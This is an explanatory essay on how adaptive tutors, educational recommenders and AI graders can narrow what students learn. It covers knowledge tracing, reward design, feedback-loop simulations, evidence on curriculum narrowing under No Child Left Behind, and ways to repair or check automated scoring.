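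Many tutoring programs estimate whether a learner has mastered a skill and move on once the estimate is high enough. Some use a simple rule, such as three right answers in a row. A common statistical method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not. Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek, in *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, describe the four numbers it needs: the chances that a learner already has the skill, learns it from one exercise, answers wrongly despite having it (a slip), and guesses correctly without it.

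Suppose a learner has a 25% chance of already having the skill, an 8% chance of learning it from an exercise, a 12% chance of slipping when she has it and a 30% chance of guessing right when she doesn't. If she gets the first question right, either she had the skill and didn't slip (0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22) or she guessed (0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225). The chance that she had the skill is therefore 0.22 / 0.445, or 49%. The program then adds the chance that the exercise taught her the skill, 8% of the remaining 51%, which makes 53%. Three more right answers raise the estimate to 97%, past the usual threshold of 95%, and the program moves on. If she had got the first question wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 13%.

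In this program, success means a right answer to the next question. The program gives a learner one kind of question until she answers it reliably, then moves her on from that skill, whether or not she can explain it or use it elsewhere.

Other programs represent skill as a number on the same scale as question difficulty. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − skill)), the formula that comparative judgement uses for pairs of scripts. These programs choose questions to meet a target success rate. For 75%, they pick questions about 1.1 units easier than the learner's skill. A higher target keeps learners on material they nearly know, and a lower one gives them harder work and more failure. Whatever the target, the programs can choose only among skills that somebody has written questions for, so a history course run this way will lean towards facts and dates.

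### Copying similar learners

Collaborative filtering recommends what similar people chose or liked. If two students did well on many of the same activities and one of them then does well on a new one, the system suggests it to the other. The method needs no information about what the activities teach, so it takes little work to set up.

Developers of educational recommenders usually measure success by clicks or ratings. *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems* (Askarbekuly and Luković, 2024) reviewed 28 journal papers on these systems, most of them for schools and universities. User ratings, either given directly or inferred from behaviour such as clicks, were the most common target, and one paper tested its system on film ratings. Only 12 of the 28 papers aimed at some measure of learning, and about a third assessed whether learners had achieved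 the intended outcomes.

Collaborative filtering pushes learners towards whatever appeals to people like them. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test on an app that teaches Muslim prayer. Collaborative filtering brought learners back most often, while a fixed sequence chosen by experts led to the highest mastery scores, though the differences may be due to chance.

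Some course recommenders predict each student's grades. If a student's predicted grade is 85 in an introductory media course and 68 in statistics, sorting by predicted grade puts media first, even if statistics would teach her more and open up more courses later. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, warn that such a system may recommend only easy courses.

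Half of the systems in the 2024 review relied on expert knowledge, such as a map of which topics must come before others, and these steer learners along the route the experts had in mind. A language model can also match courses to a student's description of her interests. Nobody has then chosen a measure of success, and the suggestions depend on associations the model picked up in training. *From Interests to Insights* (2024) tested a university course recommender of this type by changing the student's stated sex, race or sexuality. The recommender suggested a highly mathematical course more often to women and a more conceptual course on AI more often to men, although its three most frequent suggestions were the same for every group.

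### Maximising a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. After each choice, it receives a number, called the reward, and it shifts towards choices that have earned higher rewards. What the developers reward therefore largely determines which choices the program learns to make.

The reward in *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) looks sensible. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns more the harder the question is, so the program should look for the hardest question the learner can still solve. Its expected reward for a question is

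expected reward = (difficulty − difficulty of the easiest question) × chance of a right answer

The table shows which question earns the most for each of three invented learners, using the same formula as before for the chance of a right answer. Skill and difficulty are measured in units above the easiest question.

| Learner's skill | Difficulty of the best-earning question | Chance of a right answer |
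|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 69% |

The weakest learner would fail almost four questions in five, because the easiest question earns no reward even when she gets it right. The strongest would be fairly comfortable. Few real learners will be as weak as the first, but a school could easily read "the hardest question the learner can still solve" without expecting so many failures. The paper presents the reward as a way of keeping students at the edge of their ability, not as a direct measure of learning.

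Designers may also be tempted to reward speed. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide when students may use generative AI. Its reward includes a large bonus for finishing a task and a small penalty for every moment spent. Those two terms alone would probably teach the program to switch the AI on early, because that finishes tasks fastest. The developers added three terms based on theories of learning, one of which holds that students benefit from struggling with a problem before they get help. According to a review by Doroudi and colleagues, summarised in *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reinforcement learning has been most successful at ordering lessons when psychological theory constrained it.

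Newer tutors combine this approach with language models. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that teaches Python to high-school students in Taipei. Students rarely get a program right on the first try, so ordinary knowledge tracing would have shown nobody mastering anything. Instead, a language model estimates how many serious attempts a problem took and rates the student's conversations with a chatbot, giving more credit for asking for an explanation than for asking for the answer.

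From these signals the tutor estimates the student's starting level, speed of learning and "mastery ceiling", the level she would reach by solving every problem. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, picks the one with the highest predicted performance, and gives her the first problem in it. Because the tutor measures success by its own forecast, it could keep choosing easier problems if it underestimated how much a student could gain from hard ones.

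A quota limited this risk by requiring every student to complete at least two very hard, two hard and two medium problems out of about 15 in each module. Chung and colleagues set the quota to make difficulty comparable for students with the tutor and those with a fixed sequence, but it also prevented the tutor from keeping anyone on easy problems throughout. In a randomised trial, students with the tutor did better on an unaided exam than those with the fixed sequence, so the forecasts were good enough to be useful.

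An AI tutor can also choose how to teach. The tutor in *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) picks one of 20 sets of teaching instructions for each conversation with a Dutch high-school student. GPT-5-mini then checks the conversation for 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding, and a weighted total becomes the reward. The tutor therefore learns to favour conversations that a language model rates highly, so any uncertainty about LLM graders also applies to its teaching.

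In training with simulated students, this tutor settled on the same instructions in 10 of 13 subjects, although those instructions had the highest average score in only five. The loss was small, at most 0.04 on a score that averaged about 0.7. Chang and colleagues think the program was avoiding risk where it had little to gain. Still, a student taking several subjects would get much the same style of teaching in most of them.

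### How the loop closes

All these systems learn from what learners do, and what learners do depends partly on what the systems offered them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, divide this feedback loop into three stages:

1. Behaviour becomes data. A learner clicks on a statistics video because it is at the top of the list, and the log records an interest in statistics.
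2. The data train the model. It infers that learners like her want statistics, and may infer that they don't want the geometry video on page four, which none of them saw.
3. The model shapes behaviour. It ranks statistics higher for similar learners, who click on it more.

Suppose a platform offers two equally useful topics, statistics and geometry, and by chance statistics starts with 55% of the recommendations. Learners then click on statistics more, both because they see it more often and because its higher rank makes them more likely to click when they see it. If both effects are proportional to a topic's share, the odds are squared in each round, so 55 to 45 becomes 55² to 45², or about 60 to 40. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that go to statistics, both with and without some slots always split evenly between the topics.

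| Slots always split evenly | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 60 | 69 | 83 | 96 | 100 |
| A fifth | 55 | 58 | 62 | 69 | 76 | 89 |
| Three fifths | 55 | 54 | 53 | 53 | 52 | 50 |

Reserving a fifth of the slots slows the loop but doesn't stop it. Near an even split, squaring the odds doubles a small lead, so 51 to 49 becomes 52 to 48. If half the slots are always split evenly, only the other half has the doubled lead, and the overall lead stays the same. The lead shrinks, and an even split becomes stable, only when the platform reserves more than half. Real loops may well be weaker. If each round raised the odds to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them, reserving just over a third would be enough.

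After five rounds, learners appear to overwhelmingly prefer statistics, even though the topics were designed to be equally useful. Popularity can also be deserved. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that a feedback loop can do good by bringing a high-quality item to more people, but that it is hard to tell whether quality or the system made the item popular.

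### Why old data flatter the old system

Developers often test a new recommender by checking how well it predicts users' choices in an existing log. On the log from round five, a recommender that always picked statistics would be right nearly every time, while one that could identify the learners who needed geometry would score very badly. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, argue that such tests favour systems that resemble the one in use when the data were collected. Their example is MovieLens, a popular public set of film ratings. It comes from a site that uses collaborative filtering, so other collaborative filtering systems will probably do well on it. They advise platforms to record, along with what users did, at least which recommender was running at the time.

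Tutoring programs have the same problem. Pelánek and colleagues contrast them with weather forecasts, which can't change the weather. A tutoring program controls which questions a learner answers and when she stops, so it may never collect the data that would reveal its faults.

Suppose students guess at random and are right half the time, using a program that stops after three right answers in a row. One model correctly predicts a 50% success rate and another predicts 70%. Each student's last three answers are always right, so on those answers the first model has an average squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 and the second only 0.3² = 0.09, which makes the worse model look better. If each student gave a fixed number of answers, the errors would be 0.25 and 0.29, so the better model would score better.

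The distortion can also affect the program's settings. Pelánek and colleagues simulated students with known values for the four numbers in knowledge tracing, then estimated those values from the simulated students' answers.

| | True value | Estimate from 20 answers per student | Estimate when students stop after three right in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the skill | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
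| Learns it from one exercise | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slips | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guesses correctly | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

A program that used the values in the last column would estimate that nearly three quarters of students had the skill before they started. With a 95% threshold, it would declare mastery after two right answers in a row, while the true values require four. After a wrong first answer, it would still put the chance that the student had the skill at 70%, compared with 13% under the true values. The stopping rule would therefore leave students with too little practice, and the next batch of data would come from students who had stopped even sooner.

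### What simulations of loops have found

Companies rarely let outsiders watch a live feedback loop for years, so researchers simulate one. Chaney and colleagues created 100 artificial users who each picked one item per round, without repeats. Each item had a fixed value to each user. Users knew on average 98% of that value in advance, and they also favoured items near the top of the list. The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had used by the number at least one of them had used. Two students who take ten courses each, five of them in common, would score 5/15 = 0.33.

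When a recommender trained once, users became slightly more alike, but the effect faded. When it retrained every round, similar users became more alike than perfect recommendations would have made them, without getting more value. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. Recommending popular items increased similarity across the whole population the most, and matching items by their content increased it the least.

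*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study, assumed that tastes change, whereas Chaney and colleagues had assumed that they don't. It simulated one user whose interest in an item shifted by a small fixed amount each time the system showed it, in one direction if the user clicked and in the other if not. The system showed five items at a time. Under four of the five recommenders tested, the user's strongest interests and the items shown soon narrowed to the same five. The fifth recommender, which chose items at random, slowed the drift but did not stop it.

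Interests narrowed faster when the system was more accurate, because a system that knows what the user likes can reinforce it most efficiently. A growing supply of new items slowed the narrowing, since the system could avoid showing any one item too often. The model leaves out boredom and sets no limit on how strong an interest can become, so its speed can't be used to predict how fast a student's interests would narrow.

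*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a user who is probably closest to a student. She has fixed preferences but doesn't know them, and she can judge an item well only after trying similar ones. In each round the system offers two items and sees which she picks. If it starts by offering mostly programming courses, for example, she gets better at judging those but stays poor at judging philosophy courses. She may then turn down a philosophy course that would have suited her, and the system learns from the refusal.

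Yao and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case and proved a limit on the total shortfall between its recommendations and the best possible ones. If the user learns quickly, 100 times as many rounds raise that limit only about tenfold, so the limit on the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. For a slower learner, the limit on the total might rise about 32-fold, and if she never learns to judge the items, the recommendations need not improve at all. The researchers tested the algorithm only on artificial data, and the proof covers a single user whose preferences fit a simple formula.

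In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on real Amazon purchases and listening records from Last.fm, a music service, and varied how often users followed recommendations. At the end of the simulation, users who followed them more often could appear to have more varied choices. But each user's variety fell over time, however often they followed the recommendations and whichever recommender they had. A school that compares heavy and light users of a recommender only at the end of the year could wrongly conclude that it broadens students' choices, so the school needs to compare each group with its own earlier choices.

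Simulations of recommenders produce some conflicting results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop. Most recommenders in the model concentrated purchases on fewer items, but only some made users more alike. Studies of real platforms also conflict.

Most of this research concerns media and shopping, as Jannach and colleagues complain, and schools differ in ways that could make feedback loops weaker or stronger. Loops could be weaker because pupils stop getting fractions once they master them, while a listener can play the same band for years. Teachers and set curricula also limit how far a program can narrow what pupils do. But loops could be stronger because pupils doing compulsory exercises usually can't search for something else, as shoppers can.

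### Loops inside a tutor

The simulations closest to schools model a tutor that misjudges a learner and then acts on its mistake. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) models a tutor in which a language model marks short answers and sometimes marks a right answer wrong because of how the learner writes. The tutor then lowers its estimate of the learner's ability and assigns easier tasks. When the learner does well on them, the tutor treats this as evidence that the tasks are at the right level.

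Suppose a tutor adjusts its tasks so that a learner has 75% of her answers marked right. If the grader rejects 5% of her right answers, the tutor will make the tasks easier until she is really getting 0.75 / 0.95 = 79% right, which hardly matters. If it rejects 20%, she will be getting 94% right and learning little.

Kamalov and colleagues had three open language models mark matched pairs of answers that differed in language. The most affected model rejected correct answers about five percentage points more often when the language was non-standard. They then simulated 10,000 learners over 100 steps. A fifth of the learners wrote in non-standard language but started with the same range of ability as the rest. In the simulation, learners gain most from tasks close to their level and forget a little at every step.

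At a low error rate, the affected learners only got easier work. Above a critical rate, the tasks became too easy to teach them anything, their ability declined, and the tutor made the tasks easier still. Regularly retesting what learners could do closed the gap between the groups, but occasionally trying other tasks, as many recommenders do, did not.

Skipped exercises can start a similar loop. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (2026) points out that students choose which exercises to skip, so a model trained only on the answers they gave can misjudge what they know and recommend the wrong exercises. For example, a student who avoids every question on ratios may appear stronger than she is.

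Kamalov and colleagues say that their results need testing with real learners. Their simulated learners never complain that the work is too easy, and have no teacher to notice it. The critical rate also depends on how sharply learning falls off when tasks are too easy, and the simulation assumes a fairly steep drop. If real students still learn something from easy work, they would fall behind more slowly.

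## Measure whether the curriculum has narrowed

In simulations, recommenders often steer learners towards fewer and fewer topics. A school can't tell from marks whether this is happening to its pupils, because marks cover only the work pupils still do. It needs records of how pupils spend their time, ideally starting before it introduced the system.

### Three kinds of narrowing

| Kind | Example | Record that shows it |
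|---|---|---|
| Fewer subjects | Social studies loses an afternoon a week to reading practice | Timetables, or teachers' reports of weekly hours |
| Fewer skills within a subject | Mathematics shrinks to the topics the software has exercises for | Exercise logs and lesson plans, with a skill listed for each item |
| Fewer kinds of work | Pupils write only the type of essay the scorer can mark, and stop giving talks | A list of the assignments set each term, and samples of the work |

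Timetables and app logs show different things, so one can't replace the other. A timetable shows five hours of English whether the class writes poems or drills one type of essay. An app's log shows which skills pupils practised in the app, but not that the app replaced a history lesson.

Askarbekuly and colleagues found a quick way to list the skills their prayer app covers. They drew up a tree of everything a learner should be able to do, had a language model match each outcome to the exercises that test it, and corrected the matches by hand. The resulting map shows which outcomes have too few exercises. Before buying software, a school could match its syllabus to the vendor's exercise list in the same way, since the software can't recommend exercises it doesn't have.

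### The effective number of subjects

A single figure makes it easier to compare years or schools. The effective number of subjects is the number of equally taught subjects that would be as varied as the actual timetable:

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Here p is each subject's share of the time, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum inside the brackets, including its minus sign, is the entropy. With five subjects at 20% each, the entropy is 5 × 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.609, which gives exp(1.609) = 5 effective subjects. If English and mathematics instead get 40% each, science 10%, and history and art 5% each, the entropy is 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 1.26, which gives about 3.5 effective subjects.

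The same formula works for skills within a subject or for kinds of assignment, but the result depends on the choice of categories. For example, splitting English into reading and writing raises the count even if the lessons stay the same.

The count also changes little when a school drops a small subject. If the second school drops art and gives its time to history, the count only falls from 3.5 to 3.3. It can fall even when no subject loses time. If a school teaches five subjects for five hours each and then lengthens the week to add two hours of reading, the count falls from 5 to 4.95. So the minutes for each subject belong next to the count.

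The count also doesn't show whether a change was a good idea, since a weak reader may need the extra reading time. Education Week (2006) reported that some American districts had pupils skip certain subjects for a double period of reading or mathematics. Some of these districts thought low achievers needed the time to catch up, and others complained that pupils were missing important subjects. In Education Week (2007), the education scholar Sandra Stotsky defended the focus on basics by asking what a child who can't read can do. The historian Theodore Rabb replied, in effect, that subjects such as history help pupils with harder reading and mathematics. Both could be right about different children, so it helps to count separately for weak and strong readers.

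### Time moved between subjects in American schools

The best evidence on narrowing comes from schools under the No Child Left Behind Act, which put pressure on them mainly over reading and mathematics. In *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (Center on Education Policy, 2008), 349 school districts reported how their elementary timetables had changed since 2001–02. English or mathematics had gained time in 62% of districts, and 44% had also cut time from other subjects or breaks. Among districts that cut each subject, the average weekly loss was 76 minutes for social studies (36% of districts), 75 minutes for science (28%), and 57 minutes for art and music (16%).

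These are officials' recollections of timetables from five years earlier, with no comparison group. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) used a stronger method. Some states had already attached consequences to test results before the federal law, so the law changed less for them. The study compared how these states and the others departed from their earlier trends. Its data came from a national survey that asked teachers for their weekly hours in each subject both before and after the law, so nobody had to remember or guess what had changed.

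The table shows the results for teachers who taught one class most of its subjects. The last column adds the estimated effect to the earlier average.

| Subject | Share of core time, 1999–2000 | Estimated effect by 2007–08 | Share with the effect added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.6% | +2.3 points | 49.9% |
| Mathematics | 26.1% | +1.3 points | 27.4% |
| Social studies | 13.7% | −1.9 points | 11.8% |
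| Science | 12.5% | −1.7 points | 10.8% |

The effective number of subjects fell from 3.44 to 3.30, out of a possible 4. English and mathematics together gained about 45 minutes a week, while total time on the four subjects hardly changed. The gain for mathematics alone could be due to chance. In schools where more than half the pupils qualified for free lunches, social studies lost 3.5 points, over a quarter of its time.

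The district survey's figures describe only the districts that made cuts, so they are compatible with the effects that Dee and colleagues call fairly modest. Averaged over all districts, the cut in social studies is 0.36 × 76 = 27 minutes a week and the cut in science is 0.28 × 75 = 21 minutes, or 48 minutes together. That is very close to the 45 minutes, though partly by luck, since the survey counts districts and the other study counts teachers. A moderate average can therefore include a minority of districts where a subject lost a third of its time.

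Other evidence on how much time students spend on different subjects is mixed. Dee and colleagues cite a government study in which 90% of elementary teachers reported no change in time for the arts between 2004–05 and 2006–07, though teachers in schools labelled under the law as needing improvement were more likely to report a decline. The law was several years old by 2004, so the study would have missed any earlier cuts. CBS News reported a federal study which found that, between 1999 and 2003, students in grades 1 to 4 spent more time on reading and slightly less on each of mathematics, science and social studies. High-school students were taking more mathematics and science courses, possibly because of state graduation requirements, and spending less time on vocational courses.

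There is less evidence on skills and kinds of work, and most of it comes from asking teachers. Dee and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found reports that accountability moved time towards the tested subjects, and also towards particular content within subjects and particular kinds of test preparation. Fuller, Gesicki and colleagues warn in *Is the No Child Left Behind Act Working?* (2006) that teachers may cover only a limited range of a subject when similar questions return every year.

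Some findings favour the extra focus. In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing under their states' rules. Pressure had positive or neutral effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and their achievement in reading, mathematics and science. According to Dee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper, scores on low-stakes reading and science tests rose by up to 0.07 SD. If schools had damaged science learning by neglecting the subject, science scores should have fallen. But the study compares schools under more and less pressure, so it can't detect a loss that all of them shared. It also didn't measure history or art.

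It is also doubtful that the extra lesson time produced the gains. Most of it went to reading, but Dee and colleagues' earlier work found no detectable improvement in reading from the law. Mathematics scores rose with little extra time. This is a good reason to ask a school that cuts history for reading practice whether its students' reading has improved.

### What trials of recommenders have measured

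A recommender could cause any of the three kinds of narrowing, and trials of educational recommenders could in principle detect them. It helps to separate how much learners used the system, how much they learned, and what range of material they covered.

*Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week trial with Freadom, an Indian app for children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read English. Editors normally chose the same stories for everyone in a grade. For a randomly chosen group of children, collaborative filtering picked the stories in one section of the app instead. The trial included only children who had interacted with at least 60 stories, about 15% of users, because the system needs a long history to predict which stories a child will like.

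*Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) tested Maths-Whizz, an adaptive tutor, with 10,369 pupils in 63 English primary schools. Each school used it in only some year groups. The table lists these two trials alongside the two-week test of the prayer app and the five-month Python course that Chung and colleagues ran with 770 students in Taipei.

| Trial | Use | Learning | Range of material |
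|---|---|---|---|
| Freadom: personalised stories or editors' choice | 60% more engagement in that section, 14% more in the whole app | Not measured | Children with unusual tastes saw less popular stories than other children did |
| Prayer app: collaborative filtering or a fixed sequence | 6.2 sessions against 5.6 | Mastery score of 0.39 against 0.46 | Not reported separately |
| Python course: adaptive or fixed order | More time on the same number of problems | +0.15 SD on an unaided exam | Same modules for both groups, harder problems on average with the adaptive order |
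| Maths-Whizz or usual lessons only | 32 minutes a week, against a recommended 45 to 60 | +0.08 SD | None given in the evaluators' summary |

The percentages for Freadom make the gain in use look bigger than it was. Children with personalised stories finished an average of 2.25 stories across the app in the two weeks, compared with 1.89 for the others. Use is a poor substitute for a learning measure, as the prayer app's figures illustrate, though those figures may be due to chance.

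The two adaptive tutors did improve learning. In Taipei, beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. In England, pupils on free school meals gained 0.14 SD, according to *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme*, a page by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial. Eedi, a company that makes another adaptive mathematics platform, reports a gain of 0.30 SD from a two-year trial analysed by an outside evaluator. Most of the comparison schools in that trial were already using some other platform. According to *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026), teachers set Eedi's quizzes, and the software then chooses hints, videos and practice to address each pupil's mistakes. The teacher still decides the topic, which limits how far the software can narrow the course.

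The tutors' effects on range are harder to judge. Chung and colleagues' trial couldn't have found much narrowing, because both groups had the same modules and the same quota of harder problems. Maths-Whizz was less constrained. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Investigating the impact of the Maths-Whizz intelligent tutoring programme on maths attainment*, teachers could either let the tutor choose the topics or direct it to the topic they were teaching. Comparing the topics pupils covered under the two settings would be a simple test of what the tutor does when it chooses the topics.

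Maths-Whizz may also have affected other subjects. Pupils used it in addition to their usual mathematics lessons, so the 32 minutes a week must have come from another subject, a break or time at home. Those 32 minutes are about 70% of the time that No Child Left Behind moved out of science and social studies. One extra month's progress in mathematics may be worth the lost time, but a mathematics test doesn't measure what pupils did less of.

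The Freadom study comes closest to measuring range. Agrawal and colleagues counted a child as having unusual tastes if fewer than half of the stories the child had read were among the most popular quarter. When editors chose the stories, these children saw much the same mix of popular and obscure ones as everyone else. With personalised stories, they saw more obscure ones, and these children accounted for nearly all of the extra engagement.

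This shows that different children saw different stories, but not that each child read more widely. A child who likes animals could end up with only obscure animal stories. The app labels each story with a collection, such as animals or sport, so the same data could have been used to calculate an effective number of collections for each child. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment on the music service Spotify in which personalised recommendations reduced the diversity of what people listened to.

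Smaller trials tend to find gains in learning. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) summarises one in which 43 primary pupils in Singapore did better with worksheets chosen for them. In another, younger secondary pupils gained more from slightly harder recommendations than from random ones. The paper found little evidence on older school pupils.

Course recommenders could most directly narrow the range of subjects students study, and the evidence on them is the weakest. Three of the 28 systems in the 2024 review by Askarbekuly and Luković recommended courses, and none of the three papers assessed whether students learned what the courses were meant to teach. One had no evaluation, and another only compared its algorithm with others on existing data.

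Of the 28 papers in the review, nine assessed learning outcomes in some form, but two of those tested their systems only on simulated learners and two reported no evaluation. The other five, or 18% of the 28, used formal assessments of real students. None of the 28 aimed at a wide range of material. Askarbekuly and Luković left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so the share of all studies that formally assess real students could be higher or lower.

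### What a school would need to record

No published trial seems to have measured whether an AI recommender narrowed what pupils studied at school. Agrawal and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the diversity of content in digital education, and theirs covered two weeks in one app. A study that could answer the question would need the following:

- **Everything the system offered each pupil, including what the pupil ignored.** Many apps log only clicks, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. In such a log, a pupil who turned down ten poems looks the same as one who never saw a poem.
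- **The topic, skill and kind of work for each item.** A pupil's log can then give an effective number for each.
- **Minutes in every subject, from timetables.** Software for mathematics can't record a shorter history lesson.
- **The same records for the year before and for similar schools without the system.** It would be best to assign whole schools at random, since a teacher who cuts a topic usually cuts it for the whole class.
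- **A test that includes material the system rarely recommends.** This would show whether the neglect did any harm.

The number of effective topics has to be counted for each pupil first. Suppose 30 pupils each divide their practice equally among five topics, and a recommender then limits each pupil to one of them, with six pupils per topic. The class still covers five effective topics, but each pupil now covers one instead of five.

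A fair comparison also needs pupils who have done similar amounts of work. A pupil who picks at random from ten equally common topics will have met about four of them after five exercises and nearly nine after 20. A recommender that gets pupils to do more exercises will therefore seem to broaden their work even if it also picks at random. Comparing only each pupil's first 20 exercises of the term would remove that difference, and comparing their last 20 as well would help catch any narrowing that sets in later.

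## Change the system, the stakes or the review

Once a school knows how a grader or recommender has misdirected students, it can change the system, lower the stakes of its results, or have people check more of them. Easy changes are worth trying first, but each deals with only one kind of fault. For example, averaging several marks reduces random error but doesn't correct a grader's tendency to reward padding.

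### Fixes for a scorer, from cheap to expensive

An LLM grader can give the same essay a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Averaging several runs divides the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of runs, so if it is 0.5 for single marks, it is 0.25 for averages of four. A student who submits the same essay ten times and keeps the best mark would then gain about 0.4 points by luck, compared with 0.8 without averaging.

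Chiang and colleagues, who ran the Taiwanese course with the GPT-4 grader, estimated in 2024 that each marking cost 5 to 9 cents. Grading six assignments four times for each of 1,028 students would have cost about $1,200 to $2,200. Current models can grade an essay for less than a cent, so price is rarely a reason not to average the scores from several runs.

Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, so the submission that got 94 out of 10 on all 20 runs still averages 94. Another way to reduce variation is to have the model always choose the most probable next word. Chiang and colleagues advise against this because their grader sometimes returned an evaluation without a readable mark, and with that setting a rerun would have produced the same unusable text.

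Capping resubmissions is free and also limits how much students can gain by luck. With that standard deviation of 0.5, an essay that deserves a 7 can reach about 8.2 in 80 tries but only about 7.4 in three. The cap reduces real practice too, which matters in courses like the Python one, where students improved their code by resubmitting it.

It may be better to let students use the grader freely on drafts, then have the teacher run it again on the final version. About three quarters of the Taiwanese students found this acceptable. But more than half objected if they couldn't dispute the result, so the teacher needs time for appeals. About two thirds also rejected a version in which students would pay for their own practice runs, since richer students could polish their work more.

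Repairing the rubric takes longer, but it can remove a shortcut altogether. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with several language models. One writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and another confirms the flaw. A third revises the rubric so that the flawed answer loses marks, and a fourth checks that the sound criteria are still there. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia.

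Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. Without the deliberate attempt to fool the rubric, the figure was 72.8%. The questions came from benchmarks for AI systems and no students took part, so the gain in a classroom could be quite different.

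A teacher can do the same by hand. They write the worst answer that would still get full marks, fix the criterion that allowed it, and try again. After several rounds, the rubric may be so specific that it penalises good answers nobody expected. Marking a few strong but unusual essays with it will show whether this has happened.

Routing means that the program marks every answer and sends some of them to people, which is more expensive because people have to read them. Texas does this on its state tests, known as STAAR. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the program sends readers three groups of answers:

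- A random tenth, to check the program and the readers.
- Answers with unusual features, such as many words the program hasn't seen before.
- Answers on which the program has the least confidence that its score matches a person's.

The readers don't see the program's score, and their score is final. In spring 2024 they marked about 28% of the 9.7 million answers in reading and writing.

Confidence routing seems to pick out answers that the program marks badly. On low-confidence short answers, the program gave exactly the reader's score 72.5% of the time, about 15 points below its rate on the random sample. Two readers agreed 78.9% of the time, about 6 points below their rate on the random sample. Many of these answers are therefore hard for people too, and a human score on them is still uncertain.

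Sending some answers to human readers is unnecessary. Readers gave zero to between 97% and 100% of the answers flagged for unfamiliar words, and the agency is considering no longer sending them. The program automatically gives zero to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays that mostly copy the test's own text, though a person should arguably read them. In third grade, those two rules accounted for 15% of all essays.

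Routing also misses tricks that the program scores with high confidence, except when they appear in the random sample. If 1% of third-graders had used such a trick, about 300 of their essays would have been in that sample. Readers would probably have scored them correctly but might not have noticed a pattern, because they see one essay at a time. Someone has to compare the program's scores with the readers' and look for what the biggest disagreements have in common.

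Varying the tasks takes even more work, because someone has to write new ones and check that they are about equally difficult. Koretz's work on predictable questions is the best reason to do it, and his self-monitoring tests show how to mix a few unfamiliar questions into a familiar exam. But a new essay question doesn't help much if the same program marks it by the same rules. Pearson's candidates memorised templates because a template fits almost any question. Changing the form of the task, say from an essay to a summary or a letter, makes such templates less useful.

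Counting several kinds of work towards the grade usually takes the most staff time, since people have to mark much of it. Giving each pupil in a class of 30 a ten-minute oral exam takes five hours. In the grading-weights example, sensible weights made studying the best plan because each shortcut raised only one of the two marks. If a chatbot can produce everything that counts towards the grade, no weighting will help, so at least one part should be supervised.

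### How much to tell students

Hidden criteria are harder to game at first, but insiders learn them before others do, and students soon share what they find out. Students who remain unsure of the criteria may work on what they can see, such as length and spelling.

Students who aren't told how a grader works also make up explanations. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which students wrongly believed that an automated grader looked only for keywords, and often answered badly as a result. Some of Pearson's candidates put on a British accent for similar reasons.

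Students can use published criteria to study or to game the grader, so it matters what they would do if they followed the criteria to the letter. A student who reads that an essay needs a counter-argument and then writes one has practised arguing. If Edgenuity had told every pupil that a single keyword could earn full marks, far more of them would have handed in word lists, which is a reason to replace the rule. But publishing it would at least have let teachers and parents see the problem without working it out from one boy's homework.

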